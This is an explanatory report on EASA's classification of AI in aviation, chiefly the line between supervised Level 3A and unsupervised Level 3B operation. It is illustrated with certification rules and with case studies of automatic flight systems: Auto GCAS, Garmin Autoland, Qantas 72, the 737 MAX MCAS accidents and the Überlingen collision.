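# Supervised and unsupervised automatic decisions in safety-critical aircraft systems: EASA AI Levels 3A and 3B

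## Aircraft certification and EASA's AI levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates civil aviation safety in the European Union. It writes technical requirements for aircraft and their equipment and decides whether new designs meet them. Manufacturers now want to put artificial intelligence (AI) into cockpits, drones and air traffic control. EASA sorts these systems into levels by how much authority they take over from people, where authority is the ability to make a decision without another party's approval. Level 3 is the highest, and a system at this level has full authority to decide and act. A remote person can still override a supervised system (Level 3A) after an alert, but nobody can override an unsupervised one (Level 3B).

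EASA's guidance on Level 3 is a draft from June 2026. The general safety rules for aircraft systems are much older and in force, and an AI system must satisfy them like any other system.

### Certifying a system

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) lists the agency's core processes as certification, rulemaking, the approval of organisations, and standardisation. Certification is a formal finding that a design complies with the applicable requirements. The applicant, which is the company seeking approval, must produce the evidence, and EASA judges it.

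The requirements for large aeroplanes, which include airliners, are in a code called CS-25. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* opens the part on equipment and requires each item to suit its intended function. The paragraphs after it add further requirements. For many of them, EASA provides an "acceptable means of compliance" (AMC), a worked-out way of showing that a design meets the requirement. An applicant may instead use another method that also shows compliance.

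In the process EASA describes for flight-deck equipment, the applicant identifies which crew tasks the new equipment would change and how novel, complex and interconnected the equipment is. The applicant then lists the applicable requirements and proposes how to show compliance with each, for example by analysis, bench test, simulator session or flight test. EASA and the applicant agree in advance which evaluations will count. More novel equipment generally receives more scrutiny, and EASA advises companies to consult it early, before they spend money on a feature it may not accept.

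When a design has features that CS-25 does not cover, EASA can set special conditions, which are extra requirements for that one project. According to EASA, by 2023 it was already using special conditions to apply its first AI guidance to certification projects.

### Failure conditions and their targets

The central safety requirement for aircraft systems is CS 25.1309. It deals in failure conditions: the effects on the aircraft and its occupants that one or more failures or errors can cause. Early in a project, engineers go through each function, ask what would happen if it stopped or misbehaved, and grade the result. The worse the effect, the rarer it has to be. EASA gives these classes and targets:

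| Class | Typical effect | Target, average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No loss of operational capability, no added crew workload | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³, for reference only |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, a crew too stretched to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ |
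| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure means one occurrence in a billion flight hours. Historical records put serious accidents from operational and airframe causes at about one per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those. EASA therefore sets the ceiling for a new design at one system-caused serious accident per ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Nobody can check a design against that ceiling until they have analysed all the aircraft's systems together, so EASA assumes, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives each a limit of 10⁻⁹.

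The target thus applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, logs 90 million hours. Over that time, a catastrophic condition right at its limit would be expected to occur 0.09 times, a hazardous one 9 times, and a major one 900 times, or a little under once per aircraft. A hundred catastrophic conditions, all at their limits, would together be expected to occur nine times.

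Besides setting a probability limit, CS 25.1309 requires that no single failure, however unlikely, cause a catastrophic failure condition, which is why critical systems have duplicates. If two channels each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in a given hour, both will fail in that hour with probability 10⁻¹⁰, provided that the failures are independent. The probabilities can't be multiplied this way if one design mistake or one power supply can disable both channels, and EASA treats any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure. Where a catastrophe needs two failures and one of them can go unnoticed for more than a flight, the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with a given visible one must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

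These certification rules assume a crew. Crew workload helps define the severity classes, and an applicant may count on pilots to notice a failure and deal with it. EASA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error. If the indication is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the applicant may assume in the analysis that the crew takes the corrective action.

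### Development assurance levels

Failure rates suit hardware because it breaks at random. Software does not wear out, and an error in a program has the same effect whenever the same circumstances recur, so safety assessments assign no failure rate to the software itself. Exhaustive testing would show whether a program contains errors, but a complex system has too many possible states to test them all.

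Aircraft developers use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The rigour required depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. The usual scale of development assurance levels (DALs) runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E (no safety effect). An applicant can use the system's architecture to justify lower levels for some parts, for example where independently developed parts back each other up.

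The amount of testing required depends heavily on the software's development assurance level (DAL). Under DO-178, the standard for airborne software, tests at level C must execute every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change its outcome. A DAL therefore certifies how rigorously the software was developed. It is not a measured failure rate, although people sometimes treat DAL A as if it meant 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour.

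### Why a trained model is different

To build conventional software, engineers write a requirement for the system, break it into requirements for the software, and write code to meet those. A reviewer can then trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves, or a requirement forward to its code and tests.

A trained model breaks the link between each requirement and the code that implements it. For example, developers might use supervised learning (a training method unrelated to supervised operation) to build a camera system that finds the runway during an approach. They collect images in which people have marked the runway. A cost function measures how far each of the model's predictions is from the mark, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can find runways. The code that runs in flight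 is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and it would look much the same if the model had been trained to detect birds. Everything specific to runways is in the weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Tests could execute every line of the flight code without showing whether the model can find the runway in haze.

EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September that a machine-learning model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it, so gaps or bias in the data carry over into the behaviour. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that existing standards such as DO-178 are insufficient for AI because development has shifted from requirements to data. These standards lack what EASA calls learning assurance, a planned process for showing that a trained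 model meets its requirements and performs well enough on data it was not trained on.

Uncertainty is not new to certification. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA points out that failure-rate data for ordinary components are often imprecise too, and that applicants already have to allow for this conservatively. Its standard for AI is that the risk should be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system.

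EASA said it would initially accept AI components with models trained on labelled examples only if they contained no hardware or software item at DAL A or B. For models that learn from unlabelled data, it would accept only DAL D. It also ruled out reducing the assurance level for items inside an AI component. These limits are most restrictive for the functions where full authority would matter most, and EASA intends to revisit them as experience accumulates.

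### The operational domain and the ODD

Stating the conditions in which a model is supposed to work is much more important if nobody can trace its behaviour to requirements. Aircraft have always had operating limits, but EASA found the usual way of recording them too informal for AI and introduced two formal descriptions of them.

The operational domain (OD) sets out the conditions, such as geography and weather, in which the whole AI-based system should function as intended. It also records where the acceptable range of one condition depends on another. For example, a landing aid might work with a low sun or a wet runway, but not with the glare produced when the two are combined.

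The operational design domain (ODD) refines the OD for the AI component. For the runway finder, the OD might be "daylight, visibility above 5 km, paved runways". The ODD would have to specify the brightness, contrast and viewing angle of the camera image, and how many pixels the runway fills. Developers use the ODD to decide which data to collect, and in service the system can compare incoming data with it. A condition omitted from the ODD will therefore be missing from both the training data and the in-service check.

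The unofficial essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarises the opening chapters of EASA's June draft, reports that EASA now describes the two domains as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer can no longer tell which rule produced an output, but can tell whether it arose inside the declared conditions. This is a weaker claim because a model can still be wrong inside its ODD, and the domain alone does not show how often.

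### AI Levels 0 to 3

A DAL reflects how much harm a failure could do, while the AI level reflects the division of work and authority between the system and the end user, who may be a pilot, a remote operator or an air traffic controller. EASA based the scale on a model of automation published in 2000 by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues. The model separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision.

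EASA recently added Level 0 to the three levels of Issue 02. It describes Level 0 as automated acquisition and analysis of information with no direct end-user interaction and no link to decision-making. Software that processes sensor data in the background would be an example.

At Level 1, the AI assists a person who makes every decision. Level 1A systems improve the information the person sees, for instance by adding a prediction. Level 1B systems help the person choose, for example by suggesting a radio frequency that the pilot confirms or changes.

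Level 2 systems can select and carry out actions, but the end user can intervene in every action and remains accountable for the operation. In Level 2A (cooperation), the tasks follow a fixed pattern and the person keeps full authority. EASA's example is an approach at decision height, the point at which the aircraft must continue to land or go around. The AI may decide to land, and the pilot may go around anyway. In Level 2B (collaboration), the person has partial authority, and the person and the AI can reassign tasks during the operation. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that talks with a human pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. During a descent, it might manage the speed while the pilot handles attitude and trim.

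At Level 3, the person no longer has a general ability to intervene. For example, one operator might oversee a fleet of drones and end a single drone's flight when an alert comes in.

Under Issue 02, EASA assigns AI levels only to systems that contain a machine-learning model, so a conventional autopilot has none, however automated it is. A system with several functions takes the highest level that any of them reaches, and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. EASA assigns the level once, according to the most that the system can do, so it does not change during a flight as an autopilot's mode can. EASA uses this level together with the assurance level to decide which objectives apply. Neither a high AI level nor a severe failure condition by itself implies the other.

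### The status of a concept paper

The levels come from EASA concept papers, which are guidance and not law. EASA describes the objectives in Issue 02 as a first usable set, not as definitive or detailed guidance, and following them does not guarantee approval. They still matter because EASA can use them in individual certification projects, and applicants have little else to plan with until formal rules exist.

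EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, the first version of its guidance to explore Level 3, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. In a separate formal rulemaking process, EASA published proposed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025.

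## What separates supervised from unsupervised operation

EASA wrote Issue 02 as guidance for Levels 1 and 2, but it also had to define Level 3 so that applicants could tell where Level 2 ends. The definitions depend on how much authority the end user keeps once the AI can decide and act automatically.

### The four grades of authority

| EASA's grade | AI level | What the end user can do | End user's authority |
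|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | 2A | Monitor actively, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| Supervised | 2B | Monitor actively and intervene in every action, while the AI takes some decisions fairly independently | Partial |
| Safeguarded | 3A | Oversee the operation and, after an alert, override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it | Limited |
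| Non-supervised | 3B | Nothing, because no end user takes part | Not applicable |

The largest step is from supervised to safeguarded operation. A pilot working with a Level 2B system can intervene in any of its actions for any reason. At Level 3A, a person can override only some decisions, only after an alert, and only for safety or security reasons. An operator could end the flight of a drone that has raised an alarm, but the definition would not cover rerouting a healthy drone because another route looked quicker.

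The AI can have "full authority" over a flight while a person has "limited authority" over the same flight because neither needs the other's approval. The system can act on its own, and once an alert has come in, the person can override it. The person may then take back partial or full authority, depending on what has happened and on the concept of operations, which is the applicant's description of how people will use the system. The system is still classed as Level 3A while the person is in control.

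EASA calls Level 3A "safeguarded" and, in Issue 02, uses "supervised" for Level 2B systems, such as the virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a human pilot. "Supervised operation" is still a natural name for Level 3A, because someone who oversees a drone remotely is supervising it in the ordinary sense. But anyone who reads EASA's "supervised" in that sense will draw the line between supervised and unsupervised operation one level too low, between 2B and 3A instead of between 3A and 3B.

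Supervised and unsupervised learning refer to training a model with and without labelled data, not to whether anyone supervises it in operation. Issue 02 covers only models that stay frozen after approval, so learning ends before the system enters service, and EASA applies the same classification rules whichever training method the developers used. Either kind of model could land an aircraft unsupervised or feed a display that a pilot watches constantly.

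### Why each system has one fixed level

A system's tasks can change during a flight. EASA gives the example of an AI that manages an aircraft's altitude, which might control the flaps, ailerons, thrust and speed during the initial climb but only the speed in the cruise. The AI level stays fixed because the applicant has to produce the evidence before approval and cannot collect more training data when the pilot hands over a task.

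EASA said in 2021 that its levels were meant to classify how people use AI systems, not to serve as an automation scale. It therefore left out the finer gradations in the paper by Parasuraman and colleagues and in HARVIS, a later research project that built on the same scheme.

A similar argument supports the rule that a system is classified at the highest level it reaches. Suppose a system advises a pilot 99% of the time and acts alone the other 1%. The evidence has to cover that 1%, since nobody will be there to catch a mistake. If EASA classified systems by typical use, an applicant could obtain a low level by making the unsupervised mode rare, even though a rare mode can do as much harm each time it is used as a common one.

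To find the level, the applicant starts from the high-level tasks that the end user performs with the system. The applicant excludes tasks that people carry out alone and tasks assigned to subsystems without machine learning. EASA warns applicants not to divide the system into small functions, because they may then assign it too high a level based on functions that nobody was supposed to oversee.

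The camera system that finds the runway is an example. The pilot flies the approach with the runway marked on a display, and a system that only improves what the pilot sees is Level 1A. But the system might process many images a second, and no pilot checks each one, so the image processing taken alone would look like a non-supervised automatic decision, which is Level 3B. Because the highest level counts, splitting systems up this way would put almost all of them at Level 3B, and the scale would no longer separate an aid to the pilot from a replacement.

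An applicant could also define the task too broadly. If the task is "deliver parcels with a fleet of drones", an operator clearly takes part in it, and the classification can overlook a phase in which one drone acts entirely alone. EASA's other rules offer some protection, because the applicant must justify the classification and assume the higher level in case of doubt. The concept of operations should also include scenarios in which the system is not performing as expected, so such a phase should at least appear in the documents that EASA reviews.

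### How the line moved between 2020 and 2026

EASA did not originally divide Level 3 into A and B. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (EASA, 2020) described Level 3 as a machine performing functions with "no human intervention in operations" and people involved only in design and oversight. A machine that performed a function while a person monitored it was Level 2B. Under those definitions, a drone fleet monitored by an operator would probably have been Level 2B, but EASA now puts it at Level 3A.

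EASA started from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, which call for human oversight and distinguish between a human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "in control". It found that people could interpret these phrases differently, and proposed its levels as a version that aviation could use. Level 3 did not separate supervised from unsupervised operation, but the manufacturers' plans already did. Most manufacturers expected to progress from virtual co-pilots to autonomous flights under human supervision, and then to fully autonomous flights. The drone industry was pushing to reach full autonomy sooner.

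EASA divided Level 3 in December 2021, in Issue 01 of its concept paper, according to whether a person could override the system. A person could override a Level 3A system, which EASA called "more autonomous AI", but not a Level 3B system, which it called "fully autonomous AI". EASA also introduced the example of the drone-fleet operator, which it kept in Issue 02.

By May 2023, when it published its second roadmap, EASA was writing about "advanced automation" instead of autonomy. Issue 02, in March 2024, made this the official name of Level 3. It also changed the test that separates the two sublevels to whether an end user is in the loop of operations, which is the case at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. In both issues, EASA described the boundary as provisional and said it would refine it when it wrote the Level 3 guidance.

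The presence and override tests overlap but are not equivalent. Issue 02 defines non-supervised operation as having no end user, and infers from this that nobody can override the system. The reverse does not follow, because a person can be present but unable to override. For example, an engineer in an airline's operations centre might receive live data from an aircraft but have no means of sending it a command. In 2021 this system would clearly have been Level 3B. Under the 2024 boundary it fits neither sublevel properly, because the engineer's presence suggests Level 3A, but the definition of "safeguarded" requires an ability to override, which the engineer lacks.

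EASA also changed the role of alerts. In 2021 it gave an alert as one example of an occasion for overriding the system. In 2024 it made alerts part of the definition, and its table of levels gives the end user's authority at Level 3A as "limited, upon alerting". Read literally, this means that an operator who spots a problem before the system issues an alert would have no authority to act on it. EASA is unlikely to intend this, but an applicant designing the controls would need to know whether the operator can intervene without an alert.

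The draft Level 3 guidance came out in June 2026, two years later than the first roadmap had planned. In its announcement, EASA (2026) said that the end user in Level 3 operations may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". Presence therefore still separates the two sublevels, and the wording makes explicit that the person at Level 3A is remote. The essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the draft's sublevels similarly. It also reports that the draft would allow an independent technical system to take over supervision, an arrangement called delegated oversight. If EASA adopts this, a "non-supervised" system could still have a kind of non-human supervisor.

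In its paper for the September conference of Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA also summarised Level 3 as operation with "limited or no real-time human end-user intervention". This describes the level as a whole but doesn't distinguish 3A from 3B, because a person can be present and able to override the system without ever intervening. For example, a remote operator supervising a Level 3A system may receive no alerts during a shift and so never intervene, as is also true of the absent operator of a Level 3B system.

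### Where presence, override and watching come apart

These texts leave three possible tests for Level 3A, all found in Issue 02: whether an end user is present, whether that person can override the system, and whether that person is watching it. EASA uses presence to draw the boundary and override to define the grades, and its overview of the levels describes Level 3A as operating under "remote monitoring". The tests give the same result when one operator monitors one drone over a working link, or when a drone flies with nobody assigned to it. Many realistic operations fall between these two cases, and there the results can differ.

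| Situation | End user present? | Able to override? | Watching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, a fleet of drones, all links working | Yes, remotely | Yes, after an alert | Not each drone |
| A drone that has lost its command link | Yes, at the control station | No | Possibly, by other means |
| An AI emergency landing with passengers and an unconscious pilot | No, unless a passenger counts | Depends on the design | Passengers are |

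EASA puts the fleet operator's case at Level 3A, and the operator's presence and ability to override support that. Watching supports it only weakly, because an operator who divided an hour equally among thirty drones would look at each for two minutes. In practice the operator relies on alerts, so the ability to override is only as effective as the alerting. A drone that has miscalculated its position without detecting the error will not raise an alarm, and it is in effect unsupervised while the error goes undetected. It is still classified as Level 3A because the operator has a role and a working override command. The level does not indicate whether the operator can use that command in time, which depends on how the remote supervision is designed.

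If the command link to one drone fails while it is over a town, the operator at the control station may still be able to follow the drone on radar but cannot send it commands. Under the 2021 test, the drone operates at Level 3B until the link returns, while under the 2024 test it remains at Level 3A because the operator is still present. The level can't change in flight, so the applicant must choose one during development.

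The drone's classification depends largely on what controls it after the link fails. If a conventional program makes it climb to a set height and follow a stored route home, that function contains no machine learning, and EASA's rules leave it out of the classification. The drone can then stay at Level 3A even though nobody can stop it on the way home. The June draft would probably not change this. It extends the guidance to symbolic AI, but *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA distinguishes symbolic AI from traditional programs in which engineers wrote every rule by hand.

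The case is different if a trained model takes over when the link is lost and picks a landing site from camera images, a type of use EASA suggested in 2020 when it said machine learning could help drones cope with a lost link. EASA tells applicants to classify a system by its full capability and to assume the higher level in case of doubt. Both rules point to Level 3B, because the model would choose where to land in a populated area with nobody able to overrule it, and its designers would have built it for that situation. An applicant might still argue that link loss is only a degraded mode of a supervised operation. Issue 02 does not discuss lost links, so the applicant could reasonably ask EASA for a ruling.

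Suppose the only pilot of a small aircraft loses consciousness, and an AI system with a trained model chooses an airport, flies there and lands with the passengers on board. EASA's test concerns end users, the people who work with the system in operation. The pilot was an end user but can no longer act. The passengers may be watching, but they have no part in flying the aircraft, so the natural classification is Level 3B.

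The manufacturer could complicate this by fitting a button that lets a passenger cancel the landing. EASA asks applicants to list the intended end users with their roles, responsibilities and expected training, and an applicant might list "passenger, no training". The system would then have an end user who could override it, but it would be odd if a button and an extra line in a document were enough to make the operation supervised. The passenger cannot judge whether the AI has chosen a bad runway, and cancelling the landing would leave nobody able to fly the aircraft. The definition of "safeguarded" supports this view, because the override is meant to keep the operation safe, and this button would more often endanger it. A trained pilot on the ground who received an alert and could take control by data link would be a much better reason for choosing Level 3A, though that arrangement would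 raise the lost-link problem again, this time with passengers on board.

A system that can complete a landing with no end user is Level 3B even when the pilot stays well and could switch it off at any moment, as is the case on nearly every flight. The manufacturer has to produce evidence for the landing without a pilot, even if the aircraft always takes off with a healthy one.

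## Automatic systems that already act without the pilot

Some aircraft in service carry systems that take control without the pilot's approval. None of those described here uses machine learning, so none has an EASA AI level, but they show what has happened when a machine had the authority to act and the pilot could not, or did not, stop it. These systems have saved pilots who would otherwise have died, but they have also caused accidents.

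### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. They can pass out when a hard turn drains blood from the brain, become disoriented, or fixate on a target. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a summary by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes. In autumn 2014, the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS).

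The software's programme manager, Doby (2014), explained in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* that it combines the aircraft's position and velocity with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up. According to AFRL, the system checks the terrain around both the current and the projected position and starts the recovery at the last instant. A conscious pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick.

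The system waits so long because fighter pilots often dive and fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighter units, requires Auto GCAS to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. A fixed minimum height would not meet this requirement, because the height needed to recover depends on the dive angle and on the square of the speed. The software therefore has to predict the recovery as well as the collision. An aircraft diving at 55 degrees and 650 knots that pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and constant speed loses about 3,800 feet before it is level. At half the speed, it loses about 950 feet.

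Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, published the timeline of one Auto GCAS save. An instructor saw a student diving and called "2 recover!" as the student passed 12,320 feet at 587 knots. Two seconds later the student was at 10,800 feet in a 55-degree dive, and the instructor called again. Just under two seconds after that, during a third call, the system began the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, with the aircraft losing more than 1,000 feet per second. The instructor noticed the danger before the system acted, but could only call to the student, who did not respond.

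Popular Science reported two more saves, both over a test and training range in Nevada, in which the pilots lost consciousness under high g-forces. The system engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft, and the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving their lives.

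*Auto GCAS*, a page by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 saves, involving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL's summary lists one fewer of each and projects that the system could prevent 98% of these crashes. Both counts come from organisations that helped develop the system, but a save is easier to establish than most safety claims because the recorded flight path shows where the aircraft was heading.

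Neither count includes unnecessary activations, and the only evidence about those is indirect. Fighter Sweep interviewed several current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked the system. Pilots who regularly fly close to the ground would probably object quickly if the software took the controls when nothing was wrong.

### Garmin Autoland

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot after a few seconds, while Garmin's Autoland system for light aircraft takes over when the pilot may be unable to land. A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a button, and it can also start itself if the pilot stops responding. It selects an airport within range based on the runway, terrain and weather, then flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. It also radios air traffic control and shows instructions to the passengers. A pilot who is able to fly can take over at any time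 by disconnecting the autopilot.

The first reported use of Garmin Autoland in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025). A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers, and landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. King Air Magazine notes that the aircraft dated from 1984 and had received Autoland ten months before the flight.

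Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025) reports that the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. Garmin's emergency descent mode, which brings an aircraft down to breathable air, engaged automatically. The pilots were conscious and chose to let Autoland continue. The article corrected early reports of an incapacitated pilot after the operator issued a statement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control.

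The landing shows that the whole sequence can work in a real emergency. However, two qualified pilots sat at the controls and could have taken over, so it does not show how safe Autoland is when nobody can correct it. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed in half of all emergencies would have had an even chance of succeeding in this one.

The news summary service Particle News reported that the automated radio calls announced "pilot incapacitation". If so, controllers received false information about the crew. Software can detect that nobody is touching the controls, but from that alone it cannot distinguish an unconscious pilot from one who has decided not to interfere. The error did no harm here, because controllers would want to clear the way for the aircraft in either case.

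### Flight-envelope protection and Qantas 72

Auto GCAS and Autoland rarely activate, but flight-envelope protection is active on almost every flight of aircraft that have it. In a fly-by-wire airliner such as the Airbus A330, computers translate the pilot's sidestick movements into commands to the control surfaces. The computers also keep the aircraft within set limits on speed, pitch, bank, structural load and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

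When the measured angle of attack exceeds a threshold, the computers lower the nose by moving the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, even if the pilot pulls back on the sidestick. If enough related equipment fails, the computers disable some protections. After further failures, they disable all of them and move the control surfaces in direct proportion to the pilot's inputs.

Nobody can count the stalls this has prevented. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on Qantas flight 72, found only one case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, in which a particular design flaw made the computers wrongly push the nose down.

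That case occurred on 7 October 2008, in cruise at 37,000 feet. The A330 had three units that measured air data, each with its own angle-of-attack sensor. For most quantities, the computers used the median of the three values, which limited the effect of one wrong value. For angle of attack, they used the average of sensors 1 and 2, because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both might be wrong in the same way, and the median would then be wrong too.

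Airbus had added checks to keep false readings out of the average. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers ignored current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the deviation lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next reading without comparing it with the others. They could therefore use a false reading if a second brief spike occurred 1.2 seconds after the first began.

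The first unit began sending such spikes. The ATSB used the manufacturer's simulations to reconstruct what followed. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6 degrees, and the computers averaged the two to get about 26 degrees. Two protective functions responded together, one adding 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and the other 6. If the computers had used the median instead, the value would have stayed near 2.3 degrees and triggered neither function.

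The autopilot had already disconnected and the captain was flying by hand. He pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but for about 1.8 seconds it had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft fell 690 feet before returning to its cruising level. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less sharply, and this time the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The two drops injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. Many of the injured had not fastened their seat belts and hit the ceiling.

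Several limits kept the accident from being worse. The two functions together could command at most 10 degrees of elevator. Each computer ran its calculations in two separate channels, and when the results differed, another computer took over the elevators. After the second upset, the system switched off its high-angle protection. Below 500 feet, that protection acted only after two seconds, and by then the computers would have rejected a unit that kept sending a false value. Airbus simulated the fault just above 500 feet at approach speed and found that the aircraft would lose less than 100 feet of altitude even if the crew did nothing.

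The ATSB classified the effect as hazardous, not catastrophic. One event in 28 million hours is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the system met the limit of 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions even though the accident injured 119 people. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations during development did not reveal the flaw. Airbus redesigned the algorithm after the accident.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

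False angle-of-attack readings also led to the loss of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in accidents involving the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack.

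MCAS activated when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a single angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold. It then tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, or disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. But if they used the trim switches and the sensor still read high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Because a broken sensor can read high for the whole flight, MCAS could push the nose down any number of times, although each push was limited.

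The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the first crash. Maintenance staff had fitted a Lion Air aircraft with a sensor that read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test had not revealed the error. On the next flight, before the crash, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta. They reported some of the faults but did not mention using the cutout switches.

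A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning, 29 October 2018. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain countered it each time with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer without explaining that the aircraft needed constant correction. According to KNKT, one eight-second activation moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. The force on the control column rose to 103 pounds (about 46 kg), and the aircraft still descended. All 189 people on board died.

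Neither the aircraft's manuals nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS. Every MAX should have had a warning for disagreement between its two angle-of-attack sensors, but a software error restricted the warning to aircraft with an optional indicator that Lion Air had not chosen.

After the crash, the FAA ordered a revised procedure that told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them there. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the switches on 10 March 2019, and the flight data suggest they used them. By then MCAS had put the aircraft badly out of trim. The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the electric trim that could have reversed its effect, and the crew had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests someone had restored the power. Five seconds later MCAS acted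 again and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346.

Boeing had classified unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement, correct it immediately and follow the usual procedure for a runaway stabiliser. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed response time as three seconds. Boeing tested the failure in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore faced none of the other effects of such a fault, including conflicting speed and altitude readings and a control column that shook to warn of a stall. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses.

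The classification also affected the design, because the rule against single failures covers only catastrophic conditions. A "major" rating therefore allowed a system that depended on one sensor. Indonesian investigators, quoted by DW, said the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but had "turned out to be incorrect". Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors, World of Aviation reported.

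### Überlingen: a crew that followed the controller

A mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002 is evidence against always giving people the last word, although the MCAS accidents seem to support doing so. A Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes. Both had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the one from TCAS. Because TCAS leaves the flying to the pilots, they were not cancelling an automatic manoeuvre.

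BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, gives the sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Boeing 757 | Tupolev Tu-154M |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller starts to order a descent |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend"; crew complies about two seconds later | TCAS: "climb"; crew has just begun to descend |
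| 21:35:03 | | Controller repeats the order; crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

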